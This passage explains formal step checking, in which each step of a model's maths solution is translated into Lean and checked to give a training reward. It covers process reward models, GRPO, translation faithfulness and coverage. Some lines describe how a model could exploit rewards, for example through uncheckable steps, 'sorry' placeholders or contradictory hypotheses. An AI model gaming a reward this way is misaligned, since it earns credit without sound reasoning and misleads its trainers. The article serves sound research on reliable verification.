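# Checking a language model's written reasoning step by step in Lean, as a reward for training

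## Background: rewards for answers, rewards for steps, and proof assistants

Formal step checking grades a language model's written mathematical reasoning. Software translates each step of a solution into the language of a proof assistant (usually Lean), a program that accepts a mathematical statement only when it comes with a complete and valid proof. The results contribute to a score for the solution. Developers can use that score as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely in future.

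The method responds to a weakness in the cheapest reward available for mathematics, which compares the model's final answer with a known correct one.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Language models tend to solve harder problems when they write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. A step is one unit of it that a checker can examine by itself, usually a sentence or a line of working. Here is a chain of thought with two steps, for the equation 7 − 2x = 1:

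> Subtract 7 from both sides: 2x = −6.
>
> Divide both sides by 2: x = 3.

Both lines are wrong. Subtracting 7 leaves −2x = −6, so the first line is missing a minus sign. Half of −6 is −3, so the second line is missing one too. The two errors cancel, so x = 3 is correct.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it gives this solution full marks. A process reward depends on the steps and can penalise the bad lines. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that automatic answer-checking misgrades solutions of this kind. They argued that when the answer is wrong, step-level feedback makes learning easier because it locates the first mistake, which a bad mark for the whole solution does not. They also argued that process rewards have a safety advantage, because they directly favour reasoning that people endorse, whereas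 a model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward.

Model-written solutions can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and in *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark with human annotations, this happened more often on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found an erroneous step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 18.8% on MATH (competition problems). On two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the rates were 32.2% and 51.8%. The solutions came from models released in 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The rise with difficulty is better supported, because *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a fresh, hand-annotated sample from another model.

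### Where step labels came from before formal checks

Rewarding steps requires a way to judge them. The standard approach has been to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. Training a PRM requires many labeled steps.

Lightman and colleagues paid people to write the labels. The labellers read solutions to MATH problems one step at a time and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but made no progress or were subtly misleading. In the main phase, a labeller stopped at the first negative step. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team deliberately showed labellers persuasive solutions with wrong answers, and only about 14% of the solutions in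 the dataset reach the correct answer. Solutions like the one above, with bad steps and a correct answer, can therefore make up only a small part of it.

Labels on that scale are expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with a second model, the "completer". To label a step, the completer takes the solution up to that point and finishes it several times, eight in their training data. A program compares each final answer with the known one. A "hard" label marks the step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer, while a "soft" label is the share of continuations that do. The team labelled 160 grade-school steps by hand, and the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time when the completer wrote four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, because bad steps had more chances to pass.

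A human labeller judges the step itself, whereas a label from sampled continuations estimates the chance of still reaching the right answer from that step. The labeller would mark the faulty line 2x = −6 negative. If a completer continues from that line eight times, one continuation might still reach x = 3, either by making a second sign error that cancels the first or by correcting the first. The hard label is then "good" and the soft label is one eighth. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes such corrections as a source of false positives. A weak completer can also cause false negatives by failing from a sound step. Because the labels depend on which model writes the continuations, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats them as inherently noisy and tries to correct them.

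Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how much this difference hurts performance. They trained PRMs on labels from several sources and tested them on *ProcessBench*, where a PRM must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score, F1, combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on those that don't.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | F1 on *ProcessBench* |
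|---|---|---|
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations (the team's own) | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 |

Human labels gave the best results with the least data, but they are expensive. Sampled continuations need a final answer to compare with, no matter how much computing is used. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that proofs have no such answer, so it gets its labels from Lean instead.

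### What Lean checks

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. Its users write definitions, theorem statements and proofs as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks every proof. Most mathematical work in Lean relies on Mathlib, a community library of over a million lines. Mathlib includes, for instance, a definition of the real numbers and many facts about them. Rothgang counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in *Introduction to Mathlib*, many of them generated automatically.

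Here is the correct version of the first line of working above, as a Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem first_line (x : ℝ) (h : 7 - 2 * x = 1) :
    -2 * x = -6 := by
  linarith
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces a real number x, and assumes the original equation under the label h. The second line states the claim, and the word "by" introduces the commands, called tactics, that build the proof. The tactic here, linarith, searches for a combination of the assumptions that yields the claim by linear arithmetic. If it succeeds, it passes a full proof to the kernel, which checks it independently, so an ordinary bug in a tactic does not cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

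If the claim is instead 2 * x = -6, as the model wrote, linarith fails and Lean reports an error. The error alone does not refute the claim, because linarith also fails on many true statements. A refutation requires a proof of the claim's negation.

A writer who has no proof yet can put the word "sorry" in place of a tactic. *Control flow* in the Mathlib Manual describes sorry as a temporary placeholder that lets the rest of the file compile with a warning. It relies on an axiom, sorryAx, which Lean's documentation warns can prove anything. An automatic grader that looked only for error messages would therefore pass any statement whose "proof" was sorry. Lean's #print axioms command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it reveals a sorry even in an earlier result that the theorem uses.

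When a theorem passes these checks, Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement, given the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. This doesn't establish anything about the English sentence that the statement was supposed to express. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof, which is all Lean checks, from what the theorem means.

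A single wrong character in the translation can lead Lean to accept a faulty step. Suppose that whoever translates the model's first line types a plus for a minus in the assumption, so that h reads 7 + 2 * x = 1. The equation 2 * x = -6 follows from that assumption, so Lean correctly accepts the proof, and the faulty line gets credit. Improving the kernel would not help, because the error is in the translation of the step.

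The manual also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes every proof checker in use. Even this strictest procedure works only if the trusted statement is the intended one, and when a model translates thousands of solutions during training, nobody reads each statement to check that.

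### From scores to training: GRPO and best-of-N

Researchers can use a solution's score to train the model through reinforcement learning or to choose among its outputs without changing the model.

Much of the reinforcement learning in this field uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model writes a group of complete solutions, called rollouts, and each rollout i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm converts rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with the rest of its group:

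$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of rollouts and std is the standard deviation. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits that stop the model from changing too fast. PPO, an older method, needs a second large model to estimate how well each attempt should have gone, while GRPO uses the group average.

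Suppose four rollouts answer the equation above. One is sound, one contains the two cancelling errors, and two end with wrong answers. An outcome reward gives 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The flawed solution gets the same advantage as the sound one, so training reinforces its two false lines too. Now suppose a step check cuts the flawed solution's reward to 0. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.43, and the advantages become roughly +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. Training now discourages the cancelling errors and reinforces the sound solution more strongly.

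The jump from 1 to 1.73 comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this produces larger advantages for problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, because their standard deviation is small. In a group of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*, a lone success gets an advantage of almost 8. A single wrong verdict from a checker can have an equally large effect. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, so the rewards don't push the model in either direction.

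*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each step. It normalises the step rewards across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its step and all later steps. A sound first step can therefore still get a low advantage if bad steps follow it.

Best-of-N is simpler. The model writes N solutions, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps the highest-rated one. A PRM rates steps, so the system has to combine its ratings into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Wang and colleagues took the lowest. This choice can change which solution wins. For example, a ten-step solution rated 0.95 at every step scores about 0.60 by multiplication and 0.95 by the minimum. A three-step solution rated 1, 1 and 0.7 scores 0.7 either way, so it beats the longer solution only when the ratings are multiplied.

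Researchers usually judge a scorer by its best-of-N accuracy, which is how often the solution it selects from N candidates has the right final answer. Rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning doesn't raise this accuracy and may lower it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with eight candidates per problem, the PRM trained on their own sampled continuations selected a right answer 65.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.9% for the PRM trained on human labels, although the latter was far better at finding errors. Neither beat a plain majority vote among the eight answers, at 66.2%. Gains in best-of-N accuracy are therefore weak evidence that a scorer can tell good reasoning from bad.

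A Lean check, like a human label, judges the step itself. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, call this retrospective verification, as opposed to a prospective estimate of whether the solution will succeed. They also found that Lean does not suit every step, because some only repeat or summarise and leave nothing to prove, while others, particularly in geometry and combinatorics, are hard to express in Lean.

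Anyone training on such checks still needs to know how much of a typical solution Lean can check, and to decide how to reward the remaining steps. Giving those steps full credit would let a model earn reward by writing steps that Lean cannot check, while giving them no credit would penalise sound arguments that are hard to translate into Lean.

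## How a written step becomes a Lean theorem, and what the verdict shows

Most step checkers follow the same order, though they differ in detail. Software first splits the solution into steps. For each step, it gathers the facts that the step relies on and writes the step as a Lean theorem. It then compiles the theorem and tries to prove it, and the result is the step's verdict.

Three systems differ in when they check reasoning and what they look for. *Safe* (Liu and colleagues) checks finished solutions. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets a model send steps to Lean while it is still solving the problem, so it can revise them. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first error in a written proof.

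### Splitting the solution

The simplest rule cuts the text at every full stop and line break. Liu and colleagues found that this can leave fragments too small to check and sometimes splits numbers at the decimal point. A price of $14.40 would become "$14" and "40".

They therefore prefer to have a language model split the text, and fall back on punctuation when its output is unreadable. They tell the model not to change the text, even where it is wrong. Otherwise the model might correct a mistake while copying it, and the error would never reach Lean. FaithSieve also checks for such repairs, including small ones like dropping the word "only".

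Steps can also be too large. In one example from Ospanov and colleagues, a single step covers most of a competition problem. The step is to show that 1, 11 and 37 are the only positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9), and that they add up to 49. A strong prover could find its own proof, which would confirm the answer without testing how the model got there. More generally, if a solution argues from a to b and then from b to c, a proof that a implies c establishes neither step.

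FaithSieve therefore breaks each step into single inferences. On 350 olympiad-style problems, the version built on GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was no error, 81% of the time. Without the smaller units, its accuracy was 61%, below the 72% that GPT-5.4 scored by simply reading the proofs.

### Gathering what the step relies on

A step such as "so x = 3" depends on earlier facts, and the translator (the model that writes the formal statement) has to supply them as hypotheses. Its choice can decide the verdict. The faulty solution of 7 − 2x = 1 went from 2x = −6 to x = 3. Here is what Lean can establish about that second line under different hypotheses:

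| Hypotheses | Result for "x = 3" |
|---|---|
| The previous line, 2x = −6 | Refuted, because x would be −3 |
| The original equation, 7 − 2x = 1 | Proved, because 3 does solve it |
| Both | Proved, but so is x = 100, because the hypotheses contradict each other |

Only the first choice tests the inference the model made. But a checker can't always use the previous line alone, because many sound steps draw on facts from much earlier.

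Liu and colleagues show the translator the question and the earlier steps, and let it choose which parts to use. Hermes stores the steps that Lean has proved and, for each new statement, adds the three most similar ones. The solving model also writes some context into its request. FaithSieve tracks the known facts and the current goal at each point in the proof. If the proof splits into cases, an assumption such as "m is odd" is available only inside its own case. FaithSieve must check a newly claimed fact before using it as a premise.

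### A worked example: the price of a shirt

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount and the problem asks for the original price. The model's step concludes that it was $36. This is their Lean version, with shorter names:

```lean
theorem shirt (sale original : ℝ)
    (h₀ : sale = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale = 0.4 * original) :
    original = 36 := by
  rw [h₀] at h₁
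  ring_nf at h₁
  linarith
```

The hypotheses are h₀ and h₁, and the goal is original = 36. In the proof, rw replaces "sale" with 14.40 in h₁, giving 14.40 = 0.4 × original. Then ring_nf puts the equation into a standard form, and linarith derives original = 36.

The translator turned "60% off" into a factor of 0.4 and wrote it into a hypothesis. Lean checks that the price must be 36 if that hypothesis holds, but not whether the hypothesis describes the sale.

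The translator is a language model, and it decides what the problem means. Suppose the model solving the problem misreads "60% off" as "60% of" and answers $24. If the translator makes the same mistake, h₁ becomes sale = 0.6 * original, and Lean correctly proves that the original price is 24. If the translator reads the problem properly and writes 0.4, Lean can prove that 24 is wrong.

### Checking the translation

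Before looking for a proof, the system compiles the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. This catches bad syntax, unknown names and mismatched types. The translator gets up to three attempts in Safe and four in the main Hermes experiments.

A statement can compile and still be wrong. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division rounds down, so 1 / 2 is 0. If a translator declares a price as a natural number, the statement may compile but use the wrong arithmetic. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a related case, in which a bad translation compiles and the error appears only when Lean checks the proof.

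Hermes therefore has a model translate the Lean statement back into English, and a language model judges whether the result matches the original step. FaithSieve has a model score the statement directly:

$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}}$$

All scores run from 0 to 1. S_prem measures how well the hypotheses preserve the step's assumptions, and S_conc does the same for its conclusion. S_hol covers broader faults, such as proving the converse or assuming the thing to be proved. If a statement omits one of two assumptions and is otherwise perfect, S_prem is 0.5 and the total is about 0.71. Some faults, including a reversed implication, lead to rejection whatever the total.

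Wang and colleagues tested this filter by loosening it. With GPT-5.4, *FaithSieve*'s accuracy on the olympiad-style problems fell from 81% to 71%, about what the model achieved by reading alone. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell only from 74% to 71%, still well above the 54% that model scored by reading alone. Poorly matched Lean results seem to do more harm when the model is already a good judge.

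### Tactics and what they prove

Once the system has an acceptable statement, it looks for a proof. Many steps in ordinary solutions are short calculations, and Lean's built-in tactics can prove a good number of them without a trained model.

| Tactic | What it proves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| norm_num | Arithmetic with specific numbers | 14.4 / 0.4 = 36 |
| ring | Identities that follow from the rules of algebra | (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 |
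| linarith | Linear equations and inequalities | If 7 − 2x = 1, then x = 3 |
| nlinarith | Some inequalities with squares or products | If a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, then ab + 1 ≥ a + b |
| omega | Linear arithmetic on whole numbers | 2a = 2b + 1 has no whole-number solution |
| simp | Claims that become trivial after simplification by library lemmas | A ∪ ∅ = A |
| aesop | Claims that follow from a search through registered rules, often logic or sets | If P or Q holds, and P does not, then Q |
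| grind | Mixtures of equalities, case analysis and algebra | If a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7, then a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 9 |

The choice of tactic matters even for easy steps. According to Mathlib's documentation, linarith will find a proof for a linear problem over the rational numbers whenever one exists, but this isn't true over the integers. For example, it cannot show that 2a = 2b + 1 has no integer solution, because the equation has a fractional one, a = ½ and b = 0. The omega tactic handles this case. According to the Lean community's *Automation* page, omega isn't a full decision procedure either, but it should work on many problems.

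De Moura and Kim Morrison developed grind, the newest of these tactics, which arrived with Lean 4.22 in August 2025. The Lean Language Reference, in *The grind tactic*, compares it to a shared whiteboard, where several solvers read the facts and add new ones until they reach a contradiction with the negated goal. The manual warns against using grind where the number of cases explodes, as in large colouring or pigeonhole problems.

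Even a familiar true statement can defeat a suitable tactic. Suppose a solution uses the fact that 2ab ≤ a² + b² for all real numbers:

```lean
theorem squares (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith
```

This attempt fails because nlinarith lacks the fact that (a − b)² ≥ 0. Before calling linarith, it multiplies pairs of hypotheses together and adds the fact that any square in the statement is at least zero. That gives it a² ≥ 0 and b² ≥ 0, but (a − b)² does not appear in the statement. The proof succeeds if the last line becomes `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]`, which supplies the missing fact.

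A trained prover model can supply hints like this one, find relevant library theorems, and break a proof into cases. Safe uses DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with up to 16 attempts per statement. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the statement to prove is that |x + 4||x − 1| + |x + 4||x + 5| is zero exactly when x + 4 is zero. The proof handles the two directions separately and works through the possible signs of x + 4, x − 1 and x + 5, then uses simp_all (a stronger form of simp) and nlinarith to finish the cases.

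Ospanov and colleagues measured how much their prover model helps by removing it and relying on built-in tactics alone. With DeepSeek-V3.1 solving the problems, the share of correct answers fell from 97.4% to 93.0% on MATH problems and from 66.7% to 50.0% on the harder AIME 2025 competition. AIME has only 30 problems, so the second drop is five answers. A larger drop on harder problems still makes sense, since they contain more steps that need an idea as well as a calculation.

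### Five verdicts

The process can end in five ways, although few systems report all of them separately:

| Verdict | Meaning | Safe | Hermes | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Lean accepted a proof of the statement | Proof succeeded | Correct | Passed |
| Refuted | Lean accepted a proof that the statement is false | Not attempted | Incorrect | Refuted |
| Unproved | The prover found neither | Proof failed | Verification failure | Inconclusive |
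| Not formalised | The translator produced no acceptable statement | Formalisation failed | Verification failure | Inconclusive |
| Nothing to check | The step needs no proof | No verification required | The model does not submit the step | The system drops the sentence when splitting |

Safe does not try to refute steps, so a failed proof can mean either that the step is false or that it is true but was too hard to prove. Its "no verification required" category covers repetition and summaries, but the prompt also lets the translator skip a step that seems simple and intuitive, unless the step involves numbers. A false non-numerical step could therefore go unchecked if it seems obviously true to the translator.

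Hermes tries to prove both the goal and its negation in parallel. FaithSieve first estimates whether the step is likely to be right, then tries to either prove or refute it. It also sends pure arithmetic to SymPy, an algebra program that can check a claim like 1² + 2² = 7 without Lean.

### What it takes to refute a step

A model might write the false step "x² = 4, so x = 2." The corresponding Lean theorem has x² = 4 as its hypothesis and x = 2 as its goal. No tactic will prove the theorem, but refuting it requires a proof of its negation.

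Refuting it requires some care about what to negate. A checker might keep the hypothesis x² = 4 and try to prove x ≠ 2. That also fails, because x could be 2. The step is wrong because it claims that x must be 2 in every case, so the checker has to negate the whole statement:

```lean
theorem refutation : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 = 4 → x = 2 := by
  intro h
  have h₂ := h (-2) (by norm_num)
  linarith
```

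The proof assumes that the step holds for every real x and applies it to −2, whose square is 4. This gives −2 = 2, which linarith refutes. Some tactics help find such counterexamples. Cicolini's *omega tactic in lean* shows that omega prints a possible counterexample when it fails, but the checker still has to confirm that it works.

A refutation counts against the written step only if the translation is faithful. Suppose x is the side length of a square with area 4. The step is then correct, because a length cannot be negative. But if the translator omits the hypothesis x > 0, Lean will accept the refutation above and the checker will reject a correct step.

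### Why a true step can stay unproved

The same omission can leave a true step unproved in a system that never attempts refutations. Without x > 0, the translated statement is false, so the system cannot prove it. A true step can also go unproved because the translator wrote the wrong claim altogether.

Sometimes the Lean statement is correct, but the proof search stops before finding a proof. *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) added a step that looks ahead before grind chooses a case split. With this step, grind proved five theorems on which it had otherwise run out of time. In Hermes, raising the number of proof attempts per step from one to four, while keeping translation attempts at four, increased accuracy on a set of hard applied problems from 23.7% to 30.3%.

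For these reasons, FaithSieve treats a failed proof as inconclusive. Liu and colleagues also expect their verdicts to be noisy, and feed the whole sequence of verdicts to a small model instead of rejecting every solution with an unproved step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use a model to diagnose whether Lean failures come from mathematical mistakes or errors in the code.

### Proofs that establish too little

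Contradictory hypotheses are especially dangerous because any conclusion follows from them. One of the formalised steps that Ospanov and colleagues print has this flaw. The written step relies on the pattern that 24ⁿ ends in 6 when n is even. Its Lean version assumes this for every even natural number, which in Lean includes zero. But 24⁰ is 1, so the hypothesis is false. Lean could use it to prove the true conclusion that the number in question ends in 6, or a false one, such as that it ends in 7.

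Translating the statement back into English would probably not reveal the problem, because the English version would also say "when n is even". Automated tactics such as linarith and grind can prove a theorem from contradictory hypotheses without any warning, because they work by looking for a contradiction and may find one among the hypotheses alone. A checker can guard against this by trying to prove "False" in Lean from just the hypotheses. If that succeeds, the original proof is no evidence that the step is correct, but a failure doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent, because the prover may have missed a contradiction.

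A goal can also be weaker than the step. One step claims that 5 shirts, 6 pairs of trousers and 8 hats make 5 × 6 × 8 = 240 outfits. A translator could write the goal as 5 * 6 * 8 = 240, which norm_num proves. That would confirm the multiplication but not that multiplying is the right way to count the outfits. Hermes's translator did better on this step by defining sets of shirts, trousers and hats and stating that the set of all combinations has 240 members.

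When a model writes a whole Lean proof instead of a statement for each step, the proof may not follow the written reasoning, and powerful automation makes this problem worse. In experiments on logic problems, *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) found that very few such proofs compiled. Those that did were typically a single tactic call, such as one use of simp, and bore little resemblance to the written reasoning. Such a proof supports the conclusion but provides no basis for rewarding or penalizing any particular step. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues generate proofs for training data, they require each small Lean step to match one written explanation, and forbid a single automated call that covers several claims.

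### Valid steps that don't answer the question

A solution can pass every check and still give the wrong answer. Suppose the shirt solution correctly calculates the original price, $36, and the discount, $21.60, then gives the discount as its final answer. Each step follows from the ones before it, but the problem asked for the original price.

In a proof, the equivalent mistake is often a missing case. For example, a proof might be correct for odd numbers but leave out even ones. FaithSieve tries to catch such gaps by also checking statements derived from the proof's structure. If a proof splits into cases, the system checks that they cover every possibility, and if the proof replaces its goal with a new one, it checks that the new goal implies the old one.

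Comparing the final answer with a known one would catch the mistake about the shirt. For a proof, the checker must instead confirm that the last claim it proved is the theorem stated in the problem.

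## How much of a solution can be checked

A step is covered if it is translated into a Lean statement with the same meaning and that statement is proved or refuted. Few studies measure exactly this. Most count the statements that compile or the proofs that Lean accepts, and separately estimate how many statements preserve the step's meaning.

### Safe's verdicts on 43,652 steps

Liu and colleagues drew 500 problems at random from the MATH training set, had Llama 3.1 write solutions, and passed every step through Safe. GPT-4o translated the steps and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to prove them.

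| Result | Steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| The statement compiled and Lean accepted a proof | 25,017 | 57.3% |
| The statement compiled, but the prover found no proof | 5,792 | 13.3% |
| No compiled statement | 12,843 | 29.4% |

In total, 30,809 statements compiled. Liu and colleagues give this as 72.2% of the steps, but by their own counts it is 70.6%. Their reported proof rate of 81.2% is a share of the compiled statements, not of all steps.

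The last row combines steps that had nothing to check with steps that GPT-4o could not turn into valid Lean. Only the second kind are failures. Safe therefore proved between 57.3% and 81.2% of the steps that needed a proof. The share is 57.3% if every step in the last row needed one, and 81.2% if none did.

More attempts would probably not have proved many of the 5,792 unproved statements. The prover's success rate was already above 80% with eight attempts, half the number Safe allows.

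GPT-4o-mini sorted the compiled statements by subject. Lean accepted proofs for 82.1% of those in number theory, 81.7% in algebra, 81.4% in combinatorics and 72.3% in geometry. The combinatorics rate is surprisingly high, given that Liu and colleagues consider the subject hard to express in Lean. But the rates exclude steps that never became Lean statements, and a counting step is easy to prove if its translation keeps only the final multiplication. Geometry made up 873 of the 30,809 statements, and these were nearly twice as long on average as number theory statements.

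GPT-4o-mini also compared each compiled statement with the written step and rated the match good for 80.9%, fair for 0.4% and poor for 18.6%. The ratings cover proved and unproved statements together, so Safe's coverage, the share of steps with both a good statement and a proof, can only be given as a range. It was at least 43.9% (19,146 steps), if Lean proved all 5,871 statements rated fair or poor, and at most 57.1% (24,938 steps), if Lean proved every statement rated good. This range assumes that a small model's ratings are reliable. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on the same steps.

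Whether Lean proved a step was only loosely related to whether the solution ended with the right answer. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with right answers, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps. The figure for the two groups combined is about 54%, so a proof barely raises the chance that the answer is right, while a failed proof lowers it more. This is to be expected if most wrong solutions have only a few wrong steps, because the other steps are sound and Lean can prove them. Many of the unproved steps in solutions with right answers were also probably correct, but Safe mistranslated them or could not prove them.

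### Statements that compile but do not match

Compilation is a much easier test to pass than faithfulness, and the size of the gap depends on the subject. *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested translators on whole problem statements, with eight attempts at each. On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B produced a statement that compiled for 95% of problems, but one that a model judged faithful for only 16%. Pu and colleagues' own translator scored 93% and 47% on the same problems, and 100% and 95% on FormalMATH-Lite, another test set. These figures do not apply directly to steps, because a problem statement usually has to describe a whole situation, while a step may need only an equation.

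Human readers have also found low rates of faithfulness. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a 7B translator to check final answers to 500 MATH problems. Lean proved at least one candidate answer for 28% of the problems. When the team read the proofs, they judged about 43% of them faithful, so roughly 12% of the problems had a faithful proof. The other proofs established true but irrelevant facts, or identities of the form X = X.

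A step checker is meant to find mistakes, so how the translator handles a wrong step also matters. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) tested this on 1,179 error-free solutions from *ProcessBench*. GPT-5.2 split the solutions into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one relied on. It then made a small change to each of the 12,784 steps with a checkable claim to make the claim false. Three models reviewed the changes and on average judged 97.8% of them effective.

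Each of eight translators wrote a Lean statement for the original step and another for the altered one. A prover then made two attempts to prove or refute each statement. If Lean proves the statement for an altered step, the translator has lost the error on the way. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. If Lean refutes the statement for an original step, the translator has introduced an error. They combine these failures into one score:

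$$\text{UFLB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FNR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR} + \text{AFFR}$$

FNR is the share of original steps that Lean refutes after translation, and FPR is the share of altered steps that it proves. AFFR is the share of all steps, original and altered, for which the translator produced no valid Lean. A translator with an FNR of 5%, an FPR of 30% and an AFFR of 10% would score 27.5%.

UFLB stands for "unfaithfulness lower bound". The true rate of unfaithful translation can be higher, because the test detects silent correction only when the prover succeeds. A low score is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a translator that turned every sound step into 0 = 0 and every unsound one into 0 = 1 would score perfectly.

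Four of the translators were small models trained to write Lean, and all four often corrected errors silently. Of the four, the one from the Goedel project was the best at translating sound steps and the only one to produce valid Lean for more than 90% of steps on the three harder problem sets. But it also had the highest rate of silent correction on those sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that silent correction is a side effect of training, since developers fine-tune such models to produce correct Lean.

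The other four were general-purpose models, namely Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. They corrected errors much less often, and the Claude and Gemini models had better overall scores than Goedel on every problem set. Their prompt told them to translate mistakes exactly as written, but this did not always work:

| Altered step | Translation | Why Lean accepts it |
|---|---|---|
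| 2 × 54 = 118 | The product is 108 (StepFun, a specialised translator) | The translator fixed the arithmetic |
| The line segment is 12 units long (it is really 13) | 12 = 12 (GPT-5.2) | The segment has disappeared from the statement |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, with n a natural number (Qwen Plus) | Division of natural numbers rounds both sides down to 0 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation, with itself as a hypothesis (Claude Opus 4.7) | The statement assumes what it should prove |

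Cornish and colleagues also ran the specialised translators on errors introduced by simple text rules, such as changing the last number in a step. Most results changed by only a few percentage points. But for Goedel on the harder sets, about 9 to 11% of the altered steps moved from refuted to proved. The researchers think cruder errors are easier for a strong model to notice and fix. Some of the rule-based changes also left the step true, which could explain part of the shift.

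### Kinds of steps that escape

Some kinds of steps are hard to cover even with a good translator:

| Kind of step | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or restatement | "Let n be the number of red marbles." | There is no claim to prove |
| Reading a diagram | "From the figure, D lies between B and C, so BC = BD + DC." | The key fact comes from a picture |
| Counting argument | "Each of 10 people shakes hands with the other 9, so there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 handshakes." | The arithmetic is only part of the argument |
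| Loss of generality | "Without loss of generality, a ≤ b ≤ c." | The step claims that the other cases are similar |
| Modelling a situation | "The car covers half the distance at 40 km/h and half at 60 km/h, so its average speed is 50 km/h." | The formula may not fit the situation |
| Leap | "Checking the remaining cases leaves only n = 3." | One sentence stands for many inferences |

Plans and restatements are common. Cornish and colleagues set aside 2,298 of their 15,082 original steps (15%) because those steps only introduced notation or assigned values. If the same share held in Safe's sample, Safe would have proved about 68% of the steps that made a claim. This estimate is rough because the two teams split solutions differently.

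Most of these steps are harmless, but a restatement can be wrong. If a problem says "at least 5" and the solution restates it as "more than 5", every later step may follow correctly from the wrong condition. Lean cannot detect this error by itself, because its input does not include the English problem.

**Diagrams** supply facts that the text leaves out. In the example, a translator would probably add a hypothesis that D lies between B and C. Lean can then prove the equation without checking where D lies. If D lies beyond C, the equation is false. To check this, the translator would have to describe the whole figure in Lean and derive D's position from the conditions of the problem.

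A counting argument can get credit for its arithmetic alone, as in the earlier example of the 240 outfits. Suppose a solution calculates the number of pairs among 10 people as 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. Even if the translation defines the set of all pairs and states that it has 45 members, Lean could prove this by listing the pairs, so the proof may not test the solution's reasoning. To check why the solution divides by two, the translator would have to state that 10 × 9 counts every pair exactly twice.

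**Loss of generality** is a claim about symmetry, but a translator may treat it as an ordinary assumption. Suppose a model wants to prove this inequality for all positive numbers:

$$a^2b + b^2c + c^2a \le ab^2 + bc^2 + ca^2$$

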